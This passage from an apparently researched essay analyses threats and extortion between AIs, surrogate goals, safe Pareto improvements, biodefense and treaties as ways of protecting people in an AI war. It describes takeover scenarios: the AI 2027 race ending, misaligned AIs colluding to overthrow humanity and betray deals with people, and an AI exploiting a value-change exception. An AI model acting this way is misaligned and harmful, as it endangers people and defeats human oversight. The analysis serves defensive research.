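Obedience also makes an AI vulnerable to threats against its principals. Suppose three officials command the AI and would give up 60 units of public hardware to save their own lives. If there is again an even chance that A carries out its threat, A could extract 30 units by threatening these three people, more than it would get by threatening the whole population. An AI that valued everyone equally would give up very little in response to a threat against three people.

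A might not need to threaten anyone. Christiano observed that if an AI's aims depend on what a particular person wants, a rival can change the AI's behaviour by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by tightly controlling how they talk to others, but many would find that harder to accept than hiding from physical danger. A could also kill the principals to leave the AI with nobody to obey. It would have less reason to do so if the AI valued people for their own sake, because the AI would keep protecting the survivors.

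One advantage of an obedient AI is that its principals can decide in advance how it should respond to threats. They could order it never to give in, or assign it a surrogate goal, like those *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests, so that threats target something harmless. If they wait to decide until a threat arrives, they may be too slow. An AI that must consult a cabinet can't meet a one-hour deadline, and if the threat is carried out automatically, people could die before the ministers decide.

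## Refusing threats, and redirecting them to other targets

Nobody gains by threatening an AI that never gives in, so a known policy of refusal can deter threats. But if someone makes a threat anyway, following the policy means letting people die.

### How firm a refusal has to be

In the earlier example, B values the people A could kill as much as 40 units of hardware, and A carries out a refused threat half the time, so B would pay at most 20 units. Suppose A demands all 20, and killing the people would use up 2 units of its own resources. If B refuses with probability *r*, A's expected gain from making the threat is

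20(1 − *r*) − 0.5 × 2*r* = 20 − 21*r*.

This is positive when *r* is below 20/21, so the threat is worth making unless B is at least 95% likely to refuse.

Retaliation makes deterrence much easier. If B and its allies would hit back so hard that killing the people lost A 60 units in all, A's expected gain would be

20(1 − *r*) − 0.5 × 60*r* = 20 − 50*r*,

and a 40% chance of refusal would be enough to deter it.

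| Chance that B refuses | A's expected gain if killing loses it 2 units | Chance that people die | A's expected gain if killing loses it 60 units | Chance that people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| 30% | 13.7 | 15% | 5 | 15% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 25% | −5, so no threat | 0% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 45% | −25, so no threat | 0% |
| 96% | −0.2, so no threat | 0% | −28, so no threat | 0% |

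Without retaliation, people are in most danger when B is likely to refuse a threat, but not quite likely enough to deter A. If B refuses 90% of the time, A still finds the threat worth making. The people are safe if B always gives in and A keeps its word, or if B is almost certain to refuse and A knows it.

The 50% chance that A carries out its threat turns out not to matter. It limits what A can demand and scales what A expects to lose, so it cancels out as long as A demands the most B would pay. If B values the people at *v* and killing them loses A *c*, B has to refuse with a probability of at least

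*v*/(*v* + *c*).

An AI that valued people at 10 units would have to refuse 83% of the time to deter a threat that uses up 2 units, and one that valued them at 80 would have to refuse 98% of the time. An AI that cares more about people therefore has to refuse more often, although others will find it harder to believe that it would let people die.

### When the threat comes anyway

Once A has made its threat, refusing can no longer prevent it, and B may be tempted to give in. A knows this, so B needs a way to commit to refusing beforehand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential victim publicly announce that it will never give in, so that doing so would damage its reputation. An AI could also lock up its hardware so that it couldn't hand any over before a deadline, or let others read the code that makes it refuse.

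Some theories of decision-making lead to refusal without any such device. An AI that chooses whole policies rather than single acts may refuse because a threatener who predicted the refusal would not have made the threat. It might even ignore evidence that a particular threat is serious.

A might still threaten B because it hadn't heard of B's policy of refusing, didn't believe it, or had committed to the threat before B committed to refusing. Suppose 10% of the AIs able to make the threat would do so even against a firm refuser, and all of them would carry it out. By refusing, B loses 0.1 × 40 = 4 units on average. If B were known to give in, all the AIs able to threaten it would do so, and B would lose 20 units. Refusal looks much better on average, but it carries a 10% chance that everyone B protects will die.

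B might also be unable to meet every demand. If ten AIs each demanded 20 units and B had 50, it could satisfy only two of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively concludes that such competing threats would not work well, because they give the victim more reason to refuse everyone.

### What human kidnapping shows

The economist Reinhard Selten published a simple model of kidnapping in 1977. Killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, so a perfectly rational kidnapper would never do it. Selten assumed that a kidnapper under emotional pressure might do it anyway, and that this became more likely the further the family's offer fell short of the demand. The family therefore pays in full if the demand isn't too high, and the kidnapper demands the largest sum the family will pay in full.

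Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler asked in 1988 whether a government should vow never to negotiate with hostage-takers. They showed that the vow prevents hostage-taking only if hostage-takers believe it completely and want nothing except concessions, and if no hostage is so valuable that the government would break its word. An AI protecting all of humanity would find the last condition especially hard to meet.

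Making ransoms easier to pay can save hostages but endanger other people. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* models a family that can insure against a ransom. Insurance lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, which may reduce deaths. But if insurance also makes kidnapping more likely, the best choice in the model is for families to insure only part of the ransom.

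In the 1970s the United States adopted its policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers. In 1973 gunmen seized diplomats in Khartoum, and President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail. The captors killed two Americans and a Belgian soon afterward, and HSToday recounts that this cemented the policy. Kidnappings in Latin America and embassy takeovers later declined, and many people credited the refusal to negotiate. But governments had also destroyed many of the groups responsible, often brutally, and fortified their own embassies.

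*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical evidence for refusing. It compares changes in the rate of kidnappings across three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013, depending on the group.

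Other researchers doubt that refusing prevents kidnappings. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, told The Times of Israel in 2014 that countries that refused to deal with hostage-takers had not reduced kidnappings any more than countries that negotiated. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* finds no clear evidence that kidnappers target Americans less often because of the US policy, but strong evidence that the policy puts hostages at greater risk after capture.

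These findings may be compatible. Kidnappers respond to what governments do, and a government that promises never to pay may pay in secret. Kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until after the kidnapping. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* also points out that armed groups kidnap people for publicity and to intimidate others, so they can gain even if nobody pays.

Even on the estimates most favourable to refusal, many kidnappings would still happen. If concessions caused the whole increase of 64% to 87%, ending them would cut kidnappings by only 39% to 47%. That would greatly help a government worried about hundreds of separate abductions, but it would be little comfort to people facing a threat against everyone.

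A threat to all humanity might also come only once. A government that lets one hostage die can at least hope to protect future travellers, but if refusing a threat led to everyone's death, nobody would be left to benefit. The comparison with kidnapping fits threats against single cities better, since an AI could make many of those and remember which ones worked.

### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

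Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a different defence, which makes a threat harmless if someone carries it out. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore adopts an additional goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She comes to care about this so strongly that Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, as she might have done to save her life. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

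The sphere is a surrogate goal. Baumann chose something that almost never occurs naturally so that Alice wouldn't waste effort on it when nobody was threatening her. The goal could also stay inactive until someone made a threat, but the AI would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers of trade, which is difficult. People probably can't deliberately change what they care about in this way, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI from the start.

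Suppose B's developers seal a worthless brass disc in a vault and make B respond to threats against the disc exactly as it responds to threats against people. Breaking into the vault would use up 2 units of A's resources, the same amount as killing the people. A demands 20 units to leave the disc alone. As in one row of the earlier table, B refuses half the time, and A carries out half of the threats B refuses.

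| Outcome | Chance | Developers' loss if A threatens people | Developers' loss if A threatens the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 50% | 20 units | 20 units |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | 25% | People worth 40 units to them | A worthless disc |
| B refuses and A backs down | 25% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Average loss | | 20 units | 10 units |

A expects to gain 9.5 units either way, so it has no reason to object to the change. The developers could make the vault slightly easier to open, which would give A a small reason to prefer the disc. The developers still lose 10 units on average to extortion, but there is no longer a 25% chance that people die.

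Baumann also considers a surrogate goal of preventing something that would be good. In this example, B might act as if it wanted to prevent the planting of a forest, and A would have to plant one to carry out its threat. He thinks this version is particularly fragile.

None of this helps if A benefits from the deaths themselves. If A wants to kill the technicians who keep B's power stations running, destroying a brass disc won't achieve that. A surrogate goal also doesn't protect people who die because they live near a target.

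### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer study in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this can be established without predicting how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

Two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up. If both representatives send armies to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war. The two governments don't know what their representatives will choose, and can't agree on a fair division.

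The governments can instead tell their representatives to send a political leader without an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, but if both demand the desert, the result is a diplomatic quarrel rather than a war. Each government's instruction has to apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country that had left its army at home would be open to invasion.

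The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they make matching choices in games with the same structure.

Two AIs could do something similar by agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives this as a leading example of a safe Pareto improvement and compares it to the old custom of settling battles by single combat. In the original example of two equally strong AIs contesting 100 units of hardware, each expected 40 units from a real war. A simulated war with the same odds would destroy nothing, so each would expect 50, which gives even an AI indifferent to people a reason to agree. But Fearon's commitment problem would return if the loser could still start a real war.

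The AIs could also agree to rule out only the most destructive part of a conflict. In another of the Center's examples, one AI demands half the control over a future AI's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep their demands but agree that, if bargaining failed, they would fight for control without the device. Bystanders would still face a war, though probably a less deadly one.

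### Later work

Researchers have since looked for ways to make such agreements easier to reach. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what the parties do, such as a promise never to use a particular weapon. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) gives conditions under which each AI would, out of self-interest, join an agreement that leaves no AI worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The result depends on what each AI believes about rivals that refuse to join, and on AIs being able to check how a rival would have responded to other strategies.

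The most recent extension, in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), lets the parties pay each other. Its example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

The players promise to act in an agreed way on the choices they write down, and then write their choices on paper before acting. The promises, which include payments between the players, turn every original payoff *u* into 0.5*u* + 2.5. A clash now loses each player 2 instead of 9. A player who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and if both swerve, each gets 4 instead of 3. A player who dares alone still gets 5. Since the new payoffs have the same pattern, the players should choose as they would have before, and nobody can end up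 worse off.

In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if the parties can sell outsiders a financial contract tied to the result of the written game, such an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

A safe Pareto improvement, however, protects only the parties to a conflict, not bystanders. The weapon described earlier cuts an AI's own losses from war from 10 units to 8 by shifting the damage onto bystanders. If two AIs that don't care about bystanders agreed to fight only with such weapons, both would be better off and more people would die.

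*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) offers a way to take bystanders into account. In its model, an outsider with a stake in the result chooses which of two games others will play. The outsider can rank the outcomes in different ways and look for a game that is sure to do at least as well as the other on the chosen ranking. A government could rank outcomes by the number of civilian deaths and apply this test to a proposed treaty between AIs. It would still need the power to make the AIs accept the treaty it preferred.

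### Tests on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person or business that a model represents, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The goal was to make a model respond to the threat to burn money just as it would to the threat to spread rumours.

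Simply telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. The model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and responds to the rewritten version. It does each step without seeing its work on the others. Otherwise it might refuse more often because nobody would really be hurt.

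The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In tests on 1,216 situations where money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, the method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models and more than 10% for simple instructions when the models couldn't reason in writing first.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now far out of date. Before the researchers adjusted the prompts, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiments tested only the victim's response, so they do not show whether an AI making threats would choose the harmless target.

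### What could go wrong

A will keep threatening people unless it believes that B really cares about the disc. But B has a reason to hide its surrogate goal after adopting it, because telling others invites threats against the disc. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it. He also thinks the problem may disappear if AIs can run accurate simulations of each other.

The threat against the disc must also be about as profitable as the threat against people. If a stronger vault forced A to use up 6 units to destroy the disc, A's expected gain would fall from 9.5 units to 8.5, and it would go back to threatening people. If breaking in used up no resources, the gain would rise to 10, which would make extortion slightly more attractive. The right balance could change with technology and differ from one threatener to another. Baumann warns that A might even punish B for adopting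 a goal that made threats less profitable, by harming what B originally cared about.

B's developers could encourage A to threaten the disc instead of people by making B less willing to give in to threats against people. But if an AI ignored the disc, perhaps through incompetence, and threatened people anyway, B would refuse more often.

The most serious danger in this example is that A threatens both. If B adds the two losses together, it stands to lose 80 units instead of 40, and will give up as much as 40 units to avoid a 50% chance of losing 80. A could therefore double its demand, and people would still be in danger. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing platinum spheres of any size, with larger ones counting as worse. An AI that wanted to make a stronger threat could then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat against people,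 though B might still have to hand over more hardware.

Having several protectors creates another problem. Suppose two AIs value the same people at 40 units each but have different discs. A can demand up to 20 units by threatening one disc, or up to 20 from each protector by threatening the people, which takes no more effort. The protectors would do better to share a disc, but Baumann expects that many AIs with partly overlapping values would find it difficult to agree on a set of surrogate goals.

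Making conflict less harmful could also lead AIs to demand more. An AI that expects a failed bargain to end in a simulated war may demand 60% of the hardware rather than 50%. Its rival might then refuse to join the agreement to simulate wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying rules that would keep an AI's demands the same as if its rival hadn't joined, but researchers have not settled which rule would be enough.

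Developers might also rule out these agreements by accident. Requiring human approval for any change to an AI's values is a sensible safeguard, but it would stop an AI that couldn't reach anyone during a war from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case. The exception would need careful limits, since a misaligned AI might use it to justify other changes to its values. Developers could avoid the problem by building in the surrogate goal beforehand.

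### Who is responsible if B refuses?

If B refuses to hand over hardware and A kills a city's residents, A deserves most of the blame, because it forced the choice on B and did the killing, and could have refrained from both. Bazargan argues, however, that being coerced does not in itself reduce the coerced party's responsibility. Having few options does reduce it, but would do so just as much if chance had limited them.

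In one of Bazargan's examples, a villain throws a bomb towards thirty children in a dead-end alley. The villain expects a passer-by to save them by throwing the bomb the only other way, where it will kill the villain's enemy. A passer-by who does this is as responsible for the death as if the bomb had rolled off a roof by accident. By the same reasoning, B would be as responsible for letting the residents die as if it had refused to spend 20 units of hardware to save them from a flood.

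A's threat differs from a flood in two ways. First, giving in to A may encourage more threats. This is the usual argument for refusing, but it is weak if the threat will never be repeated. Second, Bazargan thinks people have some right not to let others use their moral commitments against them. This can justify refusing even when giving in would lead to a better result, but only if the two results are close, and losing twenty units of hardware is presumably not close to losing a million lives.

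The moral case for refusing is stronger if A demands that B harm someone else. Suppose A will kill a million people unless B cuts off the power to a hospital where one of A's human opponents is a patient. Bazargan argues that B should weigh that patient's death as heavily as an intentional killing, even if B only foresees it, because A intends it. B might still have to comply, because far more lives are at stake. The patient would still have a right to resist, or the patient's family a claim to compensation. They should act against A if they can, and against B only if A is out of reach.

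Bazargan's analysis concerns someone who is already facing a threat. Developers or a government choose a refusal policy earlier, and the people it puts at risk may have no say. In the example where one AI in ten threatens even a firm refuser, the policy saves its makers an average of 16 units of hardware but gives the residents a 10% chance of dying. The residents might accept that risk if the hardware protects them from other dangers. If it mainly protects their government's power, they would have good reason to prefer that B gave in to the threat.

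## Protecting people and keeping the Earth out of a war

An AI that refuses to give in to threats against people puts fewer of them at risk if they are physically protected. For instance, a threat to poison a city's water loses most of its force if residents can filter their own. Physical protection would also save lives in a war that began without any threat. Much of the published work on such protection concerns disease, because the same defences would help in an ordinary pandemic.

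### Slowing a pathogen

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, where the United States hurries to beat China, the leading AI kills humanity in mid-2030. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

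Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubted that this would go so smoothly. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Buterin estimated that defences already under development could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner indoor air would cut it by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can stay at home, would cut it by a further factor of 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18.

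Suppose each carrier of a disease would infect 10 others without defences. A tenfold cut in transmission would stop the outbreak from growing, and a larger cut would make it die out. With Buterin's factor of 18, each carrier would infect about 0.56 others, so an outbreak that began with 100 carriers would end after about 225 infections, including the first 100. Without defences, the sixth round of new infections alone would reach 100 million people.

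Multiplying the factors works only if the measures don't overlap, but clean air in an office does nothing for someone already in quarantine at home. Buterin's factor of four for clean air, a 75% cut in transmission, is also optimistic. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that ideal use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps in every public building in the United States would cut transmission of respiratory illnesses by 30–75% and cost $120–420 billion.

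The best trial so far found a much smaller effect. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted ultraviolet devices in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods over two years. Infections were about 9% lower with the devices on, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A second analysis, which tracked the running total of infections, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2% per week. The devices were not in bedrooms, and the trial was designed to detect a 50% reduction.

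The table keeps Buterin's other two factors and changes only the effect of clean air. The last row treats the care-home result as if it applied to the whole population.

| Reduction from clean air | Combined effect of all three measures | People each carrier infects | New infections in the sixth round, from 100 carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 times | 0.56 | 3 |
| 52.5% | 9.5 times | 1.06 | About 140 |
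| 30% | 6.4 times | 1.56 | About 1,400 |
| 9% | 4.9 times | 2.02 | About 6,800 |

Every version would slow the disease enormously, but only the strongest would stop it. Better evidence on clean air may come soon from a French trial in 12 nursing homes, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, which was due to run until April 2026. Some of its 848 devices contain hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so nobody in the homes can tell which ones are working.

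### Warning, vaccines and masks

Standard laboratory tests look for pathogens that scientists already know. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also find new ones. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on this sequencing. In Grimm's simulations, swabbing travellers at 20 airports, for $44 million, would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers.

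The existing network is much smaller. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 sites that cover 13 million people in nine states, about 4% of the US population. An attacker who knew where the monitors were could release a disease somewhere else.

If infections double every three days, a disease takes about 27 days to spread from 0.1% of the population to half of it. Detecting it at 0.015% instead of 0.1% would give about eight more days' warning. No vaccine has arrived that fast. In 2020 the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and governments and drug companies have since set a goal of 100 days. But infections could double 33 times in 100 days, in theory growing from one to eight billion, so a vaccine could help only if something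 else had already slowed the disease.

Masks could do that sooner. Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *The four pillars* (2025) recommends stockpiling rubber respirators, which filter out at least 99% of particles, last more than ten years in storage and cost less than $50 each. If an infected person and a healthy one both wore them, the healthy person's exposure would fall by a factor of about 10,000. Studies suggest that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to prevent the country's infrastructure from collapsing. Respirators for 40 million of them would cost $2 billion.

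The same people would be a military target in a war between AIs. In the earlier example, AI A used a pathogen on the human workers of its rival, B. The pathogen used up 2 of the 100 units at stake, so it was worth using only if it raised A's chance of winning from 50% to more than 52%. Respirators could remove A's reason to attack without saving every worker, but they would have to save nearly all the workers B couldn't do without.

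### Who would build the defences?

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Buterin's essay before reading it, objecting to the general idea that defensive AI would stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He also argued that Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences.

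In comments on a repost of Buterin's essay (*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*), Kokotajlo (2025), one of the people Buterin was criticising, conceded that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. Kokotajlo also accepted that a friendly AI of similar strength could build countermeasures in time. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns to make an AI loyal, so no such AI exists. The leading AIs could fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

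Kokotajlo thought even a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome. Tom Davidson replied that six months would matter little if an attacker needed years to roll out the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Davidson also suggested asking human experts to list the most promising defences and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo answered that people would never agree on whether an omission was sinister.

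A war between AIs by definition involves a rival of similar strength, but that rival must want to protect people. Buterin's defences also require that the attacker doesn't control the authorities that run local security, can't hack every defence at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need defences. Buterin excluded mirror life and mosquito-sized drones from the argument about disease, though he expected defences against them to be possible.

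Buterin's defences were meant partly to deter an AI already in a strong position from attacking humanity, because the attack might not fully succeed and might provoke a response. They are less of a deterrent to an AI that is already at war and wants to kill only enough of its rival's workers to win.

Buterin prefers protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", to hunting down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replied that societies stop murder by catching murderers, since nobody could give everyone body armour. The choice also affects the risk of war between two AIs. A rival has little reason to fear air filters, but it might reasonably misread a search for hidden weapons as preparation for a first strike.

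### Refuges

If bacteria could survive in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might, people would need clean places to eat and sleep as well as masks. *The four pillars* notes that Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens, built to withstand biological and chemical attack, but those citizens make up only about 0.2% of the world's population. People elsewhere might turn ordinary buildings into refuges by filtering air through house insulation and using a furnace fan to keep the pressure higher indoors, so that air leaks out rather than in. Nobody has shown that untrained people could do this in the two weeks they might have.

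*Last Line of Defense* proposes sheltering people in plastic bubbles supplied with filtered air under pressure. The materials could cost less than $10,000 per person per year. At that price, $1 billion a year would shelter 100,000 people, probably enough to preserve the species. Sheltering everyone would cost about $80 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of world economic output.

In *Biodefense Shelters*, vaniver argues that disease is relatively easy to hide from because walls and distance can stop it, whereas a hostile AI would look for ways in. A war between AIs would combine the two threats, since an AI that released a disease could also bomb the refuges or cut off their electricity. A refuge full of its rival's engineers would be an obvious target, and a convenient place to take hostages because everyone inside would depend on the same air supply.

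### Food without sunlight

After a nuclear war, people might need several years' worth of food. One person needs about 220 kg of dry grain a year, so five years' supply for everyone would be about 9 billion tonnes, roughly three times the world's annual grain harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain alone would cost about $2.3 trillion, and buying it quickly would raise prices for people who are already hungry.

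The alternative is to grow food that needs little or no sunlight. Seaweed can grow in cold, dim water, though it contains too much iodine for people to live mainly on it. Some bacteria feed on natural gas or hydrogen, and companies already sell protein from the natural-gas bacteria as animal feed.

Making food from hydrogen takes a lot of electricity. Humanity's food supplies about 0.8 terawatts of continuous power. Even if factories could turn 15% of their electricity into food energy, which is optimistic, feeding everyone would take about 5.5 terawatts, and the world generates only about 3.5. Two AIs at war would compete for that electricity, so food made this way would be safest if each region had its own generators and neither AI controlled them.

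Local food stores would also make people less useful as hostages. A town with two years of grain would have time to find other supplies if an AI threatened its farms. Keeping all the grain in one national store would give the AI a single target.

### Settlements off the Earth

A settlement on Mars would escape a pandemic or a nuclear winter on Earth, but a shelter on Earth would be far easier to keep going, because the planet would still have air, liquid water and normal gravity after either disaster. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, which usually houses seven people and relies on regular deliveries. That is more than $400 million per person, or over 40,000 times the estimate for a plastic bubble.

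A space settlement would protect people from a war on Earth only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, and nobody has built one that can. If two AIs agreed to spare the Earth by fighting in space, the settlers could also be caught in the fighting.

### Storing people

Christiano's most extreme suggestion for reducing humanity's vulnerability was to store people and revive them after the danger had passed. People in storage would not need farms or a mild climate, so an AI protecting them could compete on equal terms with a rival that needed neither. It could also store them far from likely targets.

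Nobody has revived a person from long-term storage. Another option is for an advanced AI to scan people's brains and run them as software. Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's notes that keeping people alive only as software might take about a trillionth of an AI's eventual resources. Leaving the Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth, which could still be hundreds of times more.

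Most people would presumably refuse to go into storage, because anyone who doubted the technology would see it as much the same as dying. Even if it worked, many would think the person who woke up was only a copy. They would also have to trust whoever stored them to win the war and then revive them. Greenblatt counts scanning people without their consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI scans its victims' brains after it has killed them.

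Storing people's minds might also create a worse kind of hostage, because an AI that captured a stored mind could run thousands of copies of it and threaten to make them all suffer.

Most of the living world could not be stored. Seed banks preserve many crops, but nobody knows how to store a working rainforest.

### What an agreement would need

Two warring AIs could also protect people by agreeing not to fight in populated areas. If both paused to move people to safety, neither would fall behind, so even an AI that cared only slightly about people would gain from pausing if it could trust its rival to do the same. They could also agree to fight only in deserts or in space, or to give up pathogens as weapons.

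If neither AI cared about people, neither would sign an agreement to protect them. The AIs might still ban a weapon that endangered their own workers or machines, and people would benefit by accident.

If B cared about the residents of cities and A didn't, B would have to give A something in return for sparing them. Suppose A would lose 2 units of hardware by avoiding cities, and B values the residents at 40 units. Any transfer of between 2 and 40 units from B to A would leave both better off. This is an ordinary trade if A would otherwise have bombed the cities for military reasons, and extortion if it wouldn't have. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate the bombing's military value.

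The AIs would need a limit that both could recognise, such as a ban on nuclear explosions, which instruments around the world can detect. A promise not to damage the biosphere too much is vague and would lead to arguments over events such as forest fires.

They would also need a way to check compliance. Satellites can detect the heat from a large industry, and an AI could hardly hide the mines supplying that industry, but a laboratory making a pathogen could look like any other laboratory.

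Finally, cheating must not give an AI an advantage. Suppose both AIs agree to pause, but A secretly keeps building, and B resumes as soon as it finds out. The table uses the earlier example, in which resources double every 30 days and the winner takes 100 units.

| Time before B finds out | A's expected gain if the odds follow the ratio of strengths | A's expected gain if they follow its fourth power |
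|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6 units | 2.3 units |
| 3 days | 1.7 units | 6.9 units |
| 10 days | 5.8 units | 21.6 units |

If B is sure to detect a violation, any penalty larger than the gain is enough to deter A. If B has only an even chance of detecting a ten-day violation, the penalty must exceed 12 units under the gentler rule and 43 under the steeper one. Daily inspections would therefore deter A better than heavy fines that it might never have to pay.

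Someone also has to enforce the penalty. Each AI could give the other an off-switch for some of its hardware in advance, but each would be tempted to accuse the other falsely. A neutral third party could hold the switches if one existed that both AIs trusted and neither could overpower.

People might try to negotiate for themselves. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, one reader suggested that an AI facing two rivals might rather ally with humanity than split the future with them. Another replied that people could not check or enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once it had won. Lukas Finnveden thought it likely that several misaligned AIs would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. So an agreement between AIs could prevent a war between them and still be a disaster for everyone else.

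### Treaties that already protect the environment and civilians

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out enemy supply routes. The Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, bans hostile changes to natural processes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

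No state has made a formal complaint under the convention. This may be only weak evidence of its strength, because nobody has shown that changing the weather is a useful way to fight. If the convention applied to AI parties, it would cover an attempt by one of them to dim the sun over a rival. It would not cover waste heat or the soot from a burning city, which are side effects rather than deliberate uses of nature as a weapon.

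Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also prohibits starving civilians, using them as shields and attacking them in reprisal, and it requires armies to avoid, where they can, putting military targets in crowded areas. Two AIs that followed these rules could not use city residents to shield their data centres.

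The Protocol's protection for nature is weaker. It forbids methods of war expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage. The damage must meet all three conditions, and many negotiators understood "long-term" to mean decades. The rule against excessive harm requires an attacker to weigh deaths against military gains, but an AI that gave people no weight would never find the deaths excessive unless someone else set the limit.

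More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, India, Israel and Iran have not. Members don't always comply. Russia and Ukraine both belong, but Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power grid. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over those strikes, but Russia doesn't recognise the court.

The clearest case of a penalty involved a country that was a party to neither treaty. In 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The Security Council held Iraq liable, and a UN commission awarded about $5.3 billion for environmental damage, which Iraq paid out of its oil revenue. The UN could collect the money because Iraq had lost the war and still had oil to sell, whereas nobody could make an AI pay if it had won its war.

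### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 sets a clear rule by banning the weapons themselves, but it has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators worked on a system of inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Russia is the only country that has asked the Security Council to investigate an alleged violation. It did so in 2022, and the Council declined.

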